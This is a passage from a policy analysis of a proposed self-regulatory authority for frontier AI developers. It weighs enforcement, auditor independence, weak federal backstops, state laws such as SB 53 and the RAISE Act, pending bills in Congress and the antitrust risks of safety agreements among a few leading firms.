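| Are there few firms with a shared reputation? | Yes | Yes, apart from foreign rivals |

Tests before release can reveal some dangerous abilities, and incident reports can reveal some failures. But a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so tests done only at release would come too late. Thomas's inspectors would examine how a company chose its data, trained the model and monitored it afterwards, even if the model never left the company. Both plans still depend on tests that can miss a danger nobody has thought of.

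The planned authority has no known way to make firms join. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, but reports on the authority name only the three founders. A careless developer could stay out, or join and resign when a rule became expensive.

A developer needs chips and data centres to train a large model and cloud companies to sell it widely, so these are possible chokepoints. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to offer a foreign model unless the SRO had certified it. Until Congress acted, the government could also limit its purchases to developers that followed approved standards, though this would matter less to a company that sells mostly to private customers.

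If the authority only certifies auditors, developers will presumably still hire them. Certification could help if the authority withdrew it from lenient firms, but the authority's founders would be the auditors' main customers. Thomas proposes that the SRO use its own inspectors and keep them separate from the staff who design the tests. Thomas models the independent board on FINRA's, where public members outnumber industry members. Since that proposal appeared, FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

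Thomas expects developers to want strict enforcement against one another, because any given rule will burden some of them more than others. This is plausible for rules that burden a rival, but less so for a test that delays every company's releases, since they would all gain if nobody enforced it. Similarly, NASD's dealers had no reason to report one another for avoiding quotes in odd eighths.

The proposed authority would start without a federal backstop. David Victor, who wants AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's peer inspections, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the American government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly. The state of CAISI, the American AI safety agency, supports this. Its director resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint,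 puts the agency's budget at $10 million a year, compared with about £66 million for its British equivalent. At Thomas's price of $1 million per engineer, the entire American budget would pay for ten engineers.

But the government has also shown it can act forcefully. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, according to Thomas. Developers can't predict when the government will stop a release, and a threat that doesn't depend on their conduct gives them little reason to behave better.

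A supervised SRO would be backed by an agency with the legal power to write rules and punish developers itself. Thomas would build that agency out of CAISI, which would need far more money and staff. The president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so the agency's willingness to act might change with each election.

State laws are the closest existing substitute. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistle-blowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. States could use these laws to punish developers that break their commitments, but the laws mostly let developers choose what to commit to.

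Their fines are also small. Suppose that skipping a required step lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $300 million, and that the state catches half of such breaches. The fine deters the developer only if

0.5 × fine > $300 million, which means fine > $600 million.

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might cost the developer much more, so the law could have some effect, mainly by making the violation public.

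Three proposals in Congress would each create a stronger backstop, a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, sets no binding federal safety standards. None had become law by early December. All three would also apply to developers outside the authority. But under Trahan's bill, compliance with the authority's standards would still depend on its members' goodwill unless a model was dangerous enough for the government to block.

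**Protecting revenue.** A rule that delays a model's release can directly reduce the company's income and may let a rival take its customers. Reporting incidents and hiring auditors costs much less. If the record of game ratings is a guide, the authority will find it easiest to agree on duties like those and hardest to agree on when a company must hold back a finished model. Safety is sometimes profitable, as it was for nuclear operators once their reactors stopped shutting down unexpectedly. Business customers may avoid a model that misbehaves, but they have less reason to avoid one that works well for them and could help a stranger design a weapon.

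A supervised SRO would face the same resistance from its members. Its advantage is that the supervisor could impose the rule anyway.

Both plans do best on having **few firms**. Three founders can watch one another far more easily than 3,000 brokerage firms can, and each has reason to fear that another's accident would bring strict laws for all. But if a nonmember or a foreign developer caused a disaster, the public might blame the whole industry, including the companies that had followed the authority's rules.

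### Safety rules that keep rivals out

Having few members makes the authority easier to run but also more like a cartel in appearance. If three leading developers agree not to release a model until it passes a test they have designed, they are agreeing to limit what they sell. American broadcasters lost in court over a rule in their code that limited advertising. A safety test is easier to justify than a limit on commercials, but an agreement to slow down development would be harder to defend than a safety test because it would be intended to restrict the companies' work.

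In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the rulebook stayed private and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Companies that were left out can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, which gives those at the meeting a head start.

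Thomas wants the law that creates the SRO to exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. Until that law passes, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that gives them similar protection. Either would make it legally safer for companies to agree on a useful test, but also on one that mainly hurts newcomers. Thomas would let startups that develop new frontier models join and vote, and argues that the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of training such a model. That is true of the money, but a startup with one model and no other income may be unable to wait three months for an inspector, while Google can.
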